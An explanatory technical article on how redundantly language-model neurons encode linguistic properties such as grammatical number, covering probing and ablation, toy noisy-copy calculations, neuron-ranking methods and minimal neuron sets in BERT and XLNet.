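# Redundancy of linguistic information across neurons: how to measure it and what it implies

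## Neurons, linguistic properties and redundancy

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, usually the next word of a passage. To do this, its neurons turn each word into long lists of numbers, which contain a lot of grammatical information. For example, a simple classifier can tell from the numbers for "keys" that the word is a plural noun. The classifier often needs only a few of these numbers, and it does about as well with a different few. Redundancy means that more neurons carry information about a linguistic property than are needed to identify it.

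Redundancy matters to people who want to explain or change a model. Someone who finds ten neurons that distinguish plural nouns from singular ones can read grammatical number from them, but doesn't yet know whether the model also encodes number elsewhere or how switching those neurons off would affect its grammar.

### Two things called a neuron

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call the feed-forward block. The attention heads move information between positions, for instance from the subject of a sentence to the position where the verb will appear. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the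 vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. The heads and the MLP block both add their results to the token's vector, and the sum is the layer's output.

Researchers define "neuron" in different ways, so a claim that "twenty neurons carry tense" means little without the definition. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) use the word for one dimension of a layer's output vector. They count 13 layers in BERT-base, an early and much-studied transformer, including the embedding layer that supplies the starting vectors. Each layer has 768 dimensions, so the model has 9,984 neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) counts the neurons behind a piece of grammar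 as units inside MLP blocks, which are the entries of the longer list after the nonlinear function. Its main model, pythia-1b, has 16 layers, each with 2,048 output dimensions and 8,192 MLP units, so it has 32,768 neurons by the first definition and 131,072 by the second. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies the term more broadly, to any single dimension of any component's output, so an attention head in BERT-base has 64 neurons.

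MLP units and the dimensions of a layer's output differ in more than number. In a purely linear system, one could rotate the coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the system's behaviour. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, use this fact to argue against assuming that each position in a vector means something. They add that nonlinear functions push meaning somewhat, though not completely, towards individual neurons. An MLP unit has such a function acting on it alone, so it is more plausibly a natural part of the model than a dimension of a layer's output is.

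The connection between the two kinds of neuron also produces redundancy by itself. Suppose a single MLP unit has a high activation on plural nouns. The block's last matrix multiplies that activation by a column of weights, one for each output dimension, and adds the result to the vector. Every output dimension with a nonzero weight receives a scaled copy of the plural signal on top of whatever else the layer writes there. One unit can thus affect hundreds of output dimensions, and a study of the dimensions will find information about grammatical number in nearly all of them.

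### Reading a property and removing it

A linguistic property is a label that a word or sentence carries, such as part of speech, tense or grammatical number. Number is a convenient example because English verbs agree with their subjects even when other words come between them. "The key to the cabinet" takes "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are". The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is singular in both, so a model that gets both verbs right must have retained the subject's number.

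To find out whether activations carry a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations while the model stays fixed. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) describe the usual method in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* They ran a trained translation model on sentences, recorded the activations for every word, and fitted a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight for each label and picks the label with the largest weighted sum. On English part of speech, the probe reached 93.5% accuracy, only 1.9 points above the 91.6% baseline of always choosing a word's most frequent tag. The accuracy of a probe that uses all the neurons under study, here 93.5%, is the full-set accuracy, the ceiling for judging any smaller set.

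In ablation, the researcher replaces the activations of some neurons with an uninformative value, usually zero or the neuron's own average, and checks whether performance drops. The simplest place to do this is at the input of the probe. Dalvi and colleagues kept a chosen share of the neurons, set the rest to zero and tested the probe they had already trained (a frozen probe). They also trained a new probe on only the kept neurons (a refitted probe). Frozen and refitted probes can lead to opposite conclusions, as a worked example will show.

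Ablation can also be done inside the running model, so that every later layer computes from the altered activations. Yao and colleagues did this with pairs like "the key" and "the keys". They measured the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.48 in the intact pythia-1b. When they replaced the activations of 18 MLP units and one attention head with averages, the difference fell to 0.76. They report this 78% drop as the necessity of the set. In general, neurons are necessary if removing them destroys the prediction.

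The word "sufficient" covers different tests. Yao and colleagues gave their 19 components the activations from the partner sentence, plural for singular or the reverse, and left the rest of the model alone. The gap went from +3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 produced by actually changing the subject. This shows that the set can change the model's choice of verb form. A stricter test is more useful for counting neurons. Under that test, a set is sufficient if it preserves a prediction when the other neurons under test are withheld or ablated. A set that passes the swap test may still fail this one, because the swap leaves all the other neurons working.

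A probe can show that neurons carry information about number, while ablating the same neurons in the running model tests whether its output depends on that information. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied Pythia-70m, a much smaller relative of pythia-1b, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a vector as a short list of active "features". They examined these features rather than neurons, and found that more of them marked plural nouns than affected the verb when altered.

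### A layer of noisy copies

A small calculation shows how a layer can contain far more information about a property than a probe needs to predict it. Let y be the number of a noun, +1 for plural and −1 for singular, with both equally common. Suppose each neuron's activation is y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, independent across neurons. The noise represents everything else that affects the neuron, such as the particular noun or the topic of the passage. The model itself is deterministic, so the same sentence always produces the same activations.

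The best probe for k such neurons averages them and predicts "plural" when the average is positive. Averaging leaves y unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1/√k. The probe is wrong only when the averaged noise exceeds 1, or √k standard deviations, in the wrong direction. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(√k), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

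A probe that reads n of these neurons has accuracy Φ(√n), so one neuron gives 84.1%, four give 97.7% and nine give 99.9%. In a layer of 100 such neurons, the full set gives Φ(10), which is effectively 100%, and four of them come within three points of that. Without those four, the probe would still reach Φ(√96), which no experiment could distinguish from 100%. The layer can be divided into 25 separate groups of four that are all equally accurate. A researcher who reported one group as "the number neurons" would be right that it is sufficient, but any other group would do as well.

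Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, a standard guide to choosing inputs for classifiers, used the two-neuron version of this example to make a seemingly opposite point. They wrote that independent copies are not truly redundant, because adding a second copy raises accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1%. They called variables redundant only if they add nothing, as when they are perfectly correlated. The disagreement is mostly about how many copies there are. The second copy adds eight points, but the tenth adds only about 0.06. In a layer of 100, every neuron is informative, but any one of them is dispensable. This is the sense of redundancy usually meant in studies of language models.

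The calculation generously assumes that the neurons' noise is independent. Two neurons that both vary with the frequency of the noun will err together, and averaging cannot remove an error that they share. Suppose the noise of every pair has correlation r. Each neuron's noise then behaves like √r times a common term plus √(1−r) times a private one, both of variance 1. Averaging over more neurons shrinks only the private part, so accuracy can never exceed Φ(1/√r). For r = 0.25, the limit is Φ(2), or 97.7%, however large the layer.

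| Neurons averaged | Accuracy, independent noise | Accuracy, noise correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 93.5% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 97.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 97.7% |

Pooling an unlimited number of these correlated neurons is equivalent to pooling exactly four independent ones. Neuroscientists encountered this problem first, in living brains. In *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994) recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously and found an average correlation of only 0.12, but their analysis showed that even this severely limits the gain from pooling. In the toy layer, a correlation of 0.12 would limit any pool to the equivalent of about eight independent neurons. The limit comes from noise that lies along the same direction as the signal, a point that *Population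 coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* develops in general form.

Correlation can also help, because averaging two neurons whose noise tends to go in opposite directions cancels more of the noise than averaging two independent neurons. Two neurons with a noise correlation of −0.5 reach the same 97.7% as four independent ones. Guyon and Elisseeff warn that a high correlation between two variables, positive or negative, does not prove that one of them is superfluous.

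### When neurons are informative only together

In the noisy-copies layer, every neuron is useful alone. The exclusive-or is the standard example of neurons that are useful only together. Suppose two neurons each take the value 0 or 1, independently and equally often, and the noun is plural exactly when the two values differ. Knowing one neuron's value leaves the probability of plural at 50%, so a probe on either neuron alone does no better than chance. A probe on both can be right every time. Deleting either neuron removes all the information about whether the noun is plural.

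Guyon and Elisseeff note a further complication that matters for language-model research, where most probes are linear. If the possible pairs of values are plotted as the corners of a square, the plural corners are diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line can classify more than three of the four corners correctly. A linear probe would therefore miss a property that the neurons do encode and that a slightly more flexible probe reads perfectly.

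A weaker form of this effect doesn't require exclusive-or and appears even with linear probes. Suppose one neuron's activation is y plus noise n, and another's is n alone. The second neuron by itself carries no information about y, while the first predicts y with 84.1% accuracy. Subtracting the second from the first gives y exactly. Scoring neurons one at a time and discarding those with low scores would remove the second neuron, reducing accuracy from 100% to 84.1%.

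### Two questions and four answers

These examples separate two questions that a single accuracy figure does not distinguish. The first is whether a probe given only a small set of neurons comes close to the accuracy of a probe given all of them. The second is whether a probe refit on all the remaining neurons, after that set is removed, recovers the full accuracy.

Testing what information remains after neurons are removed requires refitting the probe. Suppose that, in the layer of 100 noisy copies, the original probe had put all its weight on four neurons. Setting those four to zero reduces the frozen probe's accuracy to 50%. A probe refitted on the other 96 still reaches 100%, so the frozen probe's drop does not show that only those four neurons encoded the property. Information-theoretic measures can detect the same redundancy without comparing accuracies. Using such a measure, *When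 Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) found that either of two parts of a 768-dimensional vector held nearly as much syntactic information as the whole.

| Does the small set suffice? | Can a refitted probe recover the property from the rest? | The property, or the set, is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Redundant | Four neurons out of 100 noisy copies |
| Yes | No | Localized | Four noisy copies in a layer whose other 96 neurons carry only noise |
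| No | Yes | Widely spread | Four neurons out of 100 that each read 0.2y plus noise |
| No | No | Needed but not enough alone | One neuron of an exclusive-or pair |

The widely spread case is easy to confuse with redundancy. When each neuron's value is only 0.2y plus independent noise of variance 1, the accuracy of k neurons is Φ(0.2√k). All 100 together give 97.7%, and any four give only 65.5%. Deleting any four leaves 97.5%, so the property survives the deletion, just as it does with the strong copies. Removing half the layer, however, lowers accuracy to 92.1% for the faint copies, because the layer has no surplus of them, while accuracy for the strong copies stays at 100%.

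Each classification applies to a particular set of neurons and can change when the set does. One neuron of an exclusive-or pair is needed but not enough alone, while the pair together is localized if the probe is nonlinear. The classification also depends on what counts as close to full-set accuracy. Researchers usually report a minimal set, the smallest subset they found whose probe stays within a stated margin of the full-set accuracy. For the noisy copies with independent noise, a margin of three points gives a minimal set of four neurons, and a margin of one point gives six.

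Whether a subset of neurons counts as small also depends on the size of the population. A study of mouse visual cortex, *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, predicted that tens of thousands of neurons would hold 95% of the information about the direction of a moving stimulus. The region has far more neurons than that, so the study describes the code as both widely distributed and redundant. Real layers will often fall between the rows of the table in the same way.

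### Spare, irrelevant and shared neurons

The table's contrast between redundant and localized depends on distinguishing redundant neurons from irrelevant ones, a distinction that much of the literature blurs. A redundant neuron carries the property and so do others, whereas an irrelevant neuron neither carries it nor helps any other neuron reveal it. Both can be removed without loss, so a test that only counts how many neurons can be removed will not tell them apart. For example, suppose one layer has 100 noisy copies and another has four copies and 96 neurons of pure noise. Removing the same 96 neurons from each leaves an accuracy of 97.7% in both. If one instead removes the other four and refits, accuracy is 100% for the layer of copies and at chance for the other layer.

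Dalvi and colleagues (2020) explicitly count neurons that are irrelevant to a task as redundant. This suits their goal of making models more efficient, and it affects how to read their finding that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for a given task. An unknown share of that 92% duplicates information the task needs, and the rest may hold no information about the task.

John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, had already distinguished three kinds of input for machine learning in general. An input is strongly relevant if removing it always lowers accuracy, weakly relevant if it can contribute but something else can replace it, and irrelevant if it can never contribute. Their example has five inputs that are each true or false. The label is the exclusive-or of inputs 1 and 2, input 4 is always the opposite of input 2, and input 5 is always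 the opposite of input 3. Input 1 is strongly relevant because no other input can replace it. Inputs 2 and 4 are weakly relevant because a classifier needs one of them but not both. Inputs 3 and 5 are irrelevant.

Two features of this system carry over to neurons. First, each input looks useless on its own because it doesn't change the odds of the label. Second, inputs 3 and 5 duplicate each other perfectly but contain no information about the label. Two neurons whose activations rise and fall together are redundant in the sense that one predicts the other, but that correlation alone doesn't show whether either carries information about grammatical number.

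Redundancy concerns many neurons carrying one property. It is also common for one neuron to carry several properties, which interpretability researchers call polysemanticity. Sajjad and colleagues review work that found some neurons exclusive to a single concept and others that took part in several. The same neurons can be both redundant and polysemantic, as a last variation on the toy layer shows. Here z is the tense of the sentence, again +1 or −1. Two neurons output y + z plus noise, and another two output y − z plus noise. Averaging all four cancels tense and gives number with an accuracy of 97.7%. Subtracting the second pair from the first cancels number and gives tense with the same accuracy.

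If the rest of the layer holds 96 clean copies of number and none of tense, those four neurons are redundant for number, and a probe refitted without them would predict number just as well. But they hold the layer's only information about tense. A neuron can therefore be redundant for one property and indispensable for another, and deleting it because of a test for number may remove information about a property the test didn't measure.

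## Ranking neurons by what they reveal about a property

A layer with 768 dimensions contains about 2 × 10²² different subsets of ten neurons, so nobody can train a probe on each and keep the best. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, state the ideal as an optimization. Among all sets C of at most k neurons, find the one that maximizes

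Σₙ log p(label of word n | activations of word n in C)

on words held out from the probe's training. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a practical time. Researchers therefore score the neurons, rank them and take the top k.

Ranking neurons can miss the best set, because the top two must include the top one, and the best pair may not include the best single neuron. Suppose a layer contains two neurons whose exclusive-or gives the property, and a third that predicts it with 84% accuracy. The third is the best single neuron, but the best pair is the other two.

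### Weights of a linear probe

In their study of translation models, Dalvi and colleagues proposed Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which takes the ranking from the weights of a linear probe. They fit a logistic regression by minimizing

−Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

Here zᵢ is the activation vector of word i, and θ are the probe's weights. The first term measures how badly the probe predicts the labels. The second, the L1 or lasso penalty, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The third, the L2 or ridge penalty, shrinks large weights the most and rarely makes any weight zero. Using both penalties is called the elastic net.

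For a single label, such as "plural noun", the method ranks the neurons by absolute weight. For a set of labels, it builds the ranking in rounds. The first round takes, for each label, the top neurons that together hold a small percentage of that label's total absolute weight, and puts them at the head of the list. Each later round raises the percentage and appends the newly qualifying neurons, until the list is complete.

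Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, noticed that this method gives every label the same number of places in the ranking. If one label has ten important neurons and another has two, each gets five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. They instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight across the labels.

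The ranking also depends on the strength of the penalties. Dalvi and colleagues tried a grid of values on English part of speech. Their probe reached 94.0% accuracy without penalties and 93.4% with λ₁ and λ₂ both set to 0.00001, the values they chose. An L1 penalty of 0.01 on its own cut accuracy to 47.7%, which makes that probe's weights a poor guide for ranking neurons.

The scale of a neuron's activations also affects its rank. If they are ten times as large, the neuron needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, so it ranks lower unless the researcher first standardizes the activations. Standardizing does not remove correlation between neurons (collinearity), which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues list with variance and regularization (the penalties) among their reasons for distrusting rankings by weight.

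### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

Greedy selection scores sets of neurons by how well they predict the property. It tests every neuron alone and keeps the best, then tests every remaining neuron together with that one, and so on. If each test requires training a new probe, choosing 50 neurons out of 768 takes about 38,400 training runs for a single property.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reduced this to one fit. They modelled the activations for each value v of a property (for instance, past or present tense) as a multivariate normal distribution with its own mean vector μᵥ and covariance matrix Σᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

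p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σᵥ′ p(h | v′) p(v′)

where h is the word's activation vector and p(v) is how common the value is. To obtain the probe for any subset of neurons, one deletes the other neurons' entries from the mean vectors and their rows and columns from the covariance matrices. What remains is exactly the fitted distribution for that subset, with no retraining. At each step the method adds the neuron that most increases the log-likelihood of held-out labels. Unlike accuracy, log-likelihood penalizes a wrong prediction more when the probe is confident in it.

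The Gaussian probe assumes that neuron activations are normally distributed. When an added neuron's activations don't fit this assumption, the probe's estimate of the information about a property sometimes falls, even though adding a neuron can't reduce the true information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirms the problem with a rival design that shares one set of parameters across all subsets of neurons. It reports that its probes "vastly outperform" the Gaussian one as the sets grow, although the difference is smaller for accuracy than for mutual information. With ten dimensions, the Gaussian probe does about as well as the better of the two new probes, according to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a thesis that reprints the comparison.

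### Class means and sparse probes

Antverg and Belinkov also introduced a ranking that needs no probe, which they call Probeless. It computes q(z), the average activation vector of all words with label z, and gives neuron j the score

rⱼ = Σ |qⱼ(z) − qⱼ(z′)|

summed over pairs of labels. For singular and plural, the score is proportional to the gap between two averages. The method is fast, and a badly fitted probe can't distort it.

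Ranking neurons by the gap between their averages ignores how much each neuron varies around those averages. Suppose one neuron's averages for singular and plural are 2 apart with a standard deviation of 1, and another's are 4 apart with a standard deviation of 4. If the noise is normal, the first neuron predicts number with 84.1% accuracy and the second with 69.1%, yet the second ranks higher. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a variant, MeanSelect, that divides the gap by the range of the neuron's activations on words with the property.

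The methods so far come from work on the dimensions of layer outputs. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied MLP units in seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained k-sparse probes, linear classifiers with at most k nonzero weights. The simplest way to pick the k units is to take the top of a ranking by class means, by L1 weights, or by the mutual information between each unit and the label. Gurnee and colleagues added two more:

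- Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many units, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on the survivors, and repeats with a smaller k each time. Retraining matters when units overlap: once a near-copy drops out, the remaining one can take over its weight.
- Optimal sparse probing uses a cutting-plane algorithm, which tightens a bound on the best possible score until it can prove that no other set of k units does better. This is feasible only for small k.

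To save computation, both first keep only the units with the largest gaps between class means. The proof of optimality therefore covers only these units. A neuron that is useful only for subtracting another's noise has a gap of zero, so it would be discarded.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to rank single MLP units, using compound words such as "social security". They compared the 50 most predictive units in a layer with the 50 most predictive directions after randomly mixing the same activations. The single units predicted the compounds better, which supports ranking them individually.

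### What near-identical neurons do to a ranking

A layer's output is likely to contain near-copies of the same neuron, since a single MLP unit can write the same signal into hundreds of dimensions. An example with three neurons shows how these copies affect each method. As before, y is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Neuron A is y plus noise of variance 1, and A′ is almost identical to A, including the noise. Neuron B is slightly weaker, 0.9y plus independent noise of variance 1. Alone, A and A′ each predict number with 84.1% accuracy, and B with 81.6%. Using A and A′ together still gives 84.1%, because they err on the same words, while combining either with B gives 91.1%.

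The best linear probe needs a total weight of 2 on A and A′ and a weight of 1.8 on B. Its predictions are nearly the same however the 2 is split between the copies, so the split depends on the penalty. An L1 penalty is 2 whether the weights are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1. Since the copies differ slightly, L1 tends to keep whichever one fits the training sample a little better and set the other to zero. An L2 penalty is 4 for the uneven split (2² + 0²) and 2 for the even one (1² + 1²), so each copy gets a weight of 1. B then ranks first, even though it is the worst of the three neurons on its own. With ten copies of A, each would get a weight of 0.2. The elastic net falls between these cases, depending on the two penalties and on how similar the copies are.

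Greedy selection picks A or A′ first, by a small margin. The other copy then adds nothing, so B comes next. A class-mean ranking scores each neuron separately, so it places both copies above B.

| Method | Order | Accuracy of the top two |
|---|---|---|
| L1 weights | A, B, A′ or A′, B, A | 91.1% |
| L2 weights | B, then A and A′ about level | 91.1% |
| Greedy selection | A, B, A′ or A′, B, A | 91.1% |
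| Class means | A and A′ about level, then B | 84.1% |

Under L1 and greedy selection, a different sample of training words can move a neuron from first place to last, even though its information about grammatical number hasn't changed. A low rank may mean only that a higher-ranked neuron carries the same information, or that the weight is split among several neurons.

Dalvi and colleagues' data show how misleading a low rank can be. For English part of speech, the frozen probe reached 15.8% accuracy using only the lowest-ranked tenth of the translation model's neurons (about 200 of 2,000), against 69.8% using only the highest-ranked tenth. Refitting the probe raised these figures to 80.6% and 89.1%. The ranking did put the more useful neurons first, but most of the original 54-point difference came from the frozen probe's weights. However, 80.6% is still below the most-frequent-tag baseline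 of 91.6%, so the low-ranked neurons may mostly identify the word and carry little information about its role in the sentence.

### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers often judge a ranking by giving its top neurons to the same probe that produced it, so a good result may reflect a good ranking or simply a good probe. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov tested seven rankings with both a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, using up to 150 of the top neurons from each ranking. The seven were the elastic-net, Gaussian and class-mean rankings, each in normal and reversed order, plus a random ranking. The main experiments covered nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes in layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, for 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

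In almost half of the combinations, every normal ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one. In many of the others, the choice of probe mattered more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons. In other cases, the Gaussian probe failed to model the activations, and the linear probe did better with a random or reversed ranking. A researcher who tested each ranking only with its own probe would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both situations.

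With ten neurons, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear probe under six of the seven rankings. Part of that advantage came from memorization. Antverg and Belinkov ran a control task that gave each word type a random label, so a probe could succeed only by remembering words. They then subtracted accuracy on this task from accuracy on the real one. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe had the larger difference in every combination.

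Using the same probe for every ranking makes the comparison fairer. The linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking for small sets of neurons, but the ranking from its own weights overtook it as the sets grew. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that greedy selection misses good combinations as the set grows and passes over informative neurons whose activations aren't normally distributed. Weight splitting could also partly explain the linear ranking's lower accuracy on small sets, since it ranks strong but duplicated neurons lower. The class-mean ranking usually came third, though it did best in most of their experiments that intervened on multilingual BERT as it ran.

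Antverg and Belinkov also compared the top 100 neurons across languages. Two random selections of 100 from 768 would share 13 neurons on average. The class-means lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70. The Gaussian lists rarely overlapped much, which Antverg and Belinkov consider a possible weakness of the method. The low overlap may instead reflect redundancy. If many neurons could serve equally well, small differences between the Spanish and French data would be enough to make greedy selection choose different ones. The overlap counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

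### How far the methods agree

Fan and colleagues stopped using probe accuracy to evaluate rankings. A linear probe on BERT predicted part-of-speech tags with 98% accuracy from the top 100 neurons in the L2 ranking, but it also reached 92% with 100 random neurons, where chance was 50%. They attribute the high accuracy with random neurons to the probe's capacity to memorize. Redundancy among the layer's neurons would also produce it, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

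Fan and colleagues instead measured agreement between methods, on the hypothesis that neurons found by several methods are more informative. They compared six methods: class means, L1, L2, elastic net, the greedy Gaussian probe, and intersection over union (IoU). IoU marks the words on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, then divides the number of marked words that have the property by the number of words that are marked, have the property, or both. They tested the methods on the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, which have 768 neurons per layer. For each of 20 part-of-speech tags, they took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12.

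Their main score, NeuronVote, combines the other methods' ranked lists into one, giving a neuron more points the higher it ranks. It then divides the number of neurons the tested method's list shares with the combined list by the number that appear in either.

| Ranking method | BERT, layer 6 | BERT, layer 12 | RoBERTa, layer 12 | XLM-R, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.550 | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.497 |
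| Elastic net | 0.544 | 0.391 | 0.380 | 0.373 |
| L1 | 0.545 | 0.395 | 0.350 | 0.267 |
| L2 | 0.405 | 0.360 | 0.510 | 0.455 |
| IoU | 0.380 | 0.348 | 0.275 | 0.344 |
| Greedy Gaussian | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.023 |

Class means give the highest agreement in eight of the nine part-of-speech cases that Fan and colleagues report, not across all layers and models as they conclude. The exception is layer 1 of BERT, where the elastic net scores slightly higher (0.501 against 0.497). Their headline claim that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons also does not hold for every pair of methods. On BERT, overlap reached 66% between class means and the elastic net and 64% between the elastic net and L1, but L2 never overlapped with another method by more than 29%.

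The three-neuron example seems most relevant to the last layers. Agreement for L1 and the elastic net drops sharply there, while L2 rises to second place in RoBERTa and XLM-R. Fan and colleagues hypothesize that the neurons in those layers are highly correlated, though they didn't measure the correlations to test this. High correlation would fit the pattern, because L2 and class means treat near-copies alike, whereas L1 picks among them almost arbitrarily.

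Agreement is a weak standard of correctness when neurons are redundant. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could outvote a better one, and that a method that found an entirely different set of good neurons would score badly. They consider the second case more theoretical than practical. But greedy selection is designed to avoid duplicates, so it is likely to find such a set in a layer with many interchangeable neurons. The Gaussian ranking scored lowest of the six here but was the best for small sets in Antverg and Belinkov's experiment, so its low agreement doesn't show whether its neurons are poor or just different.

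### Choosing and reporting a ranking

Greedy selection or a sparse probe is the better choice for finding a small set of neurons that predicts the property, because both avoid selecting redundant neurons. Scoring neurons separately, for instance by class means divided by their spread, is better for finding as many neurons as possible that carry information about the property, but it misses neurons that are useful only in combination. Gurnee and colleagues recommend class means when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of k (the number of neurons in the probe), and optimal sparse probing when a formal guarantee is worth the computing time. The evaluation of any method should include a probe of a different type from the one used for the ranking, along with random and reversed rankings.

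Repeated runs are necessary because a single ranking doesn't show which choices among near-copies were arbitrary. Changing only the random seed for a probe's initial weights may not reveal them. The elastic-net loss has a single minimum when λ₂ is above zero, so every run that converges gives the same weights, and class means involve no random start. Each run should therefore use a new sample of training words as well as a new seed. Five samples are a reasonable minimum, as they give ten pairs of rankings to compare, but a property whose overlaps vary widely needs more. Agreement between methods is hard to interpret without knowing how well each method agrees with itself across samples. An overlap of 66% between two methods is low if each reproduces 95% of its own list on new data, but about as high as one could hope for if each reproduces only 70%.

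Reports of overlap should state the list length, the number of neurons in the pool and the overlap formula. Two lists of 50 that have 33 neurons in common share 66% of their members, but their intersection over union is 49%. The overlap expected by chance is s²/N neurons for two lists of length s from a pool of N, or about 3 for two lists of 50 from 768. It also helps to report the refitted accuracy of each list and the correlation of each unshared neuron with its closest match in the other list. When two lists have similar accuracies but few neurons in common, close matches mean that the lists contain near-copies of the same neurons, while poor matches mean that the layer carries the property in more than one way.

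## Finding how many neurons are enough

A ranking puts neurons in order but provides no cut-off. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, describe the usual way to choose one:

1. Train a probe on all the neurons under study and record its accuracy (the full-set accuracy).
2. Rank the neurons, in their case by the weights of that probe.
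3. Train a new probe on only the top N neurons.
4. Increase N and repeat step 3 until the new probe comes within a chosen margin of the full-set accuracy.

The final N is the size of the minimal set. Step 3 uses a refitted probe because the translation study showed that a frozen probe underestimates how well a small set of neurons can perform.

The count is an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set, since a better ranking of the neurons might yield a smaller one. It is also only as precise as the step size. Durrani and colleagues added 1% of the neurons at a time, about 100 in BERT-base, so a count of 400 means that the top 400 neurons were enough and the top 300 were not.

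### Word-level tasks in BERT and XLNet

Dalvi and colleagues (2020) looked for minimal sets of neurons in BERT-base and XLNet-base, a transformer of similar size with a different training objective. For each word, they joined the outputs of all 13 layers into one vector of 9,984 neurons. They trained probes on about 150,000 words and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept at least 97% of the accuracy they got with all the neurons.

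They did this for four tasks. Part-of-speech tagging is the simplest. Semantic tagging labels words by kind of meaning, such as a location or an event. Chunking divides a sentence into short phrases. CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed syntactic category from combinatory categorial grammar, and the category specifies what the word must combine with. For example, the supertag of "sees" in "Mary sees John" specifies a noun phrase on each side.

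| Task | Labels | BERT set | BERT accuracy, all neurons → set | XLNet set | XLNet accuracy, all neurons → set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 290 | 95.7% → 94.3% | 280 | 96.1% → 95.6% |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 330 | 92.2% → 90.8% | 290 | 92.2% → 91.1% |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 330 | 89.9% → 88.7% | 690 | 90.2% → 89.8% |
| Chunking | 22 | 750 | 94.4% → 93.8% | 660 | 94.1% → 93.0% |

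The largest set, BERT's 750 neurons for chunking, is 7.5% of the total. This explains the paper's claim that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for a given task.

All eight sets keep between 98.5% and 99.6% of the full-set accuracy, more than the 97% the rule requires. For part of speech in BERT, the rule requires 92.8% accuracy and the 290 neurons reach 94.3%, so a smaller set would probably have passed. The sets also exceed the threshold by different amounts, which distorts comparisons of their sizes. XLNet seems to need twice as many neurons as BERT for CCG supertags, but its set loses only 0.4 points of accuracy, while BERT's loses 1.2. Some of the difference in size may therefore come from where each search stopped.

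The 97% rule also allows a large increase in errors. BERT's full-set probe mislabels the part of speech of 4.3% of words. A probe on a smaller set that only just passed would mislabel 7.2%, or two-thirds more.

### Whether harder tasks need more neurons

Dalvi and colleagues (2020) conclude that the size of the minimal set correlates with task complexity. They class chunking and CCG supertagging as more complex than part-of-speech and semantic tagging. Averaged over both models, chunking needed 705 neurons and CCG supertagging 510, compared with 310 for semantic tagging and 285 for part-of-speech tagging.

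BERT's counts fit less well. CCG supertagging and semantic tagging each take 330 neurons, although there are 17 times as many supertags and they are harder for the probe to predict. Chunking has the fewest labels but takes more than twice as many neurons as CCG supertagging, which Durrani and colleagues consider the richer syntactic task, almost equivalent to parsing the sentence.

The tie at 330 depends on an unusually low full-set accuracy for CCG supertags. A probe on BERT's layer 7 alone predicts them with 91.9% accuracy, while the probe on all 13 layers reaches only about 90%. The 13 layers include layer 7, so they can't contain less information. The more likely cause is that the larger probe had about 12.7 million weights to fit (9,984 neurons times 1,272 labels) and only 150,000 words to fit them on. If the threshold is instead 97% of the best single layer's accuracy, CCG supertags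 require 89.1%, and the 330 neurons fall short at 88.7%. The semantic-tag set still passes, with 90.8% against a required 90.6%. By this standard, CCG supertags need more neurons than semantic tags.
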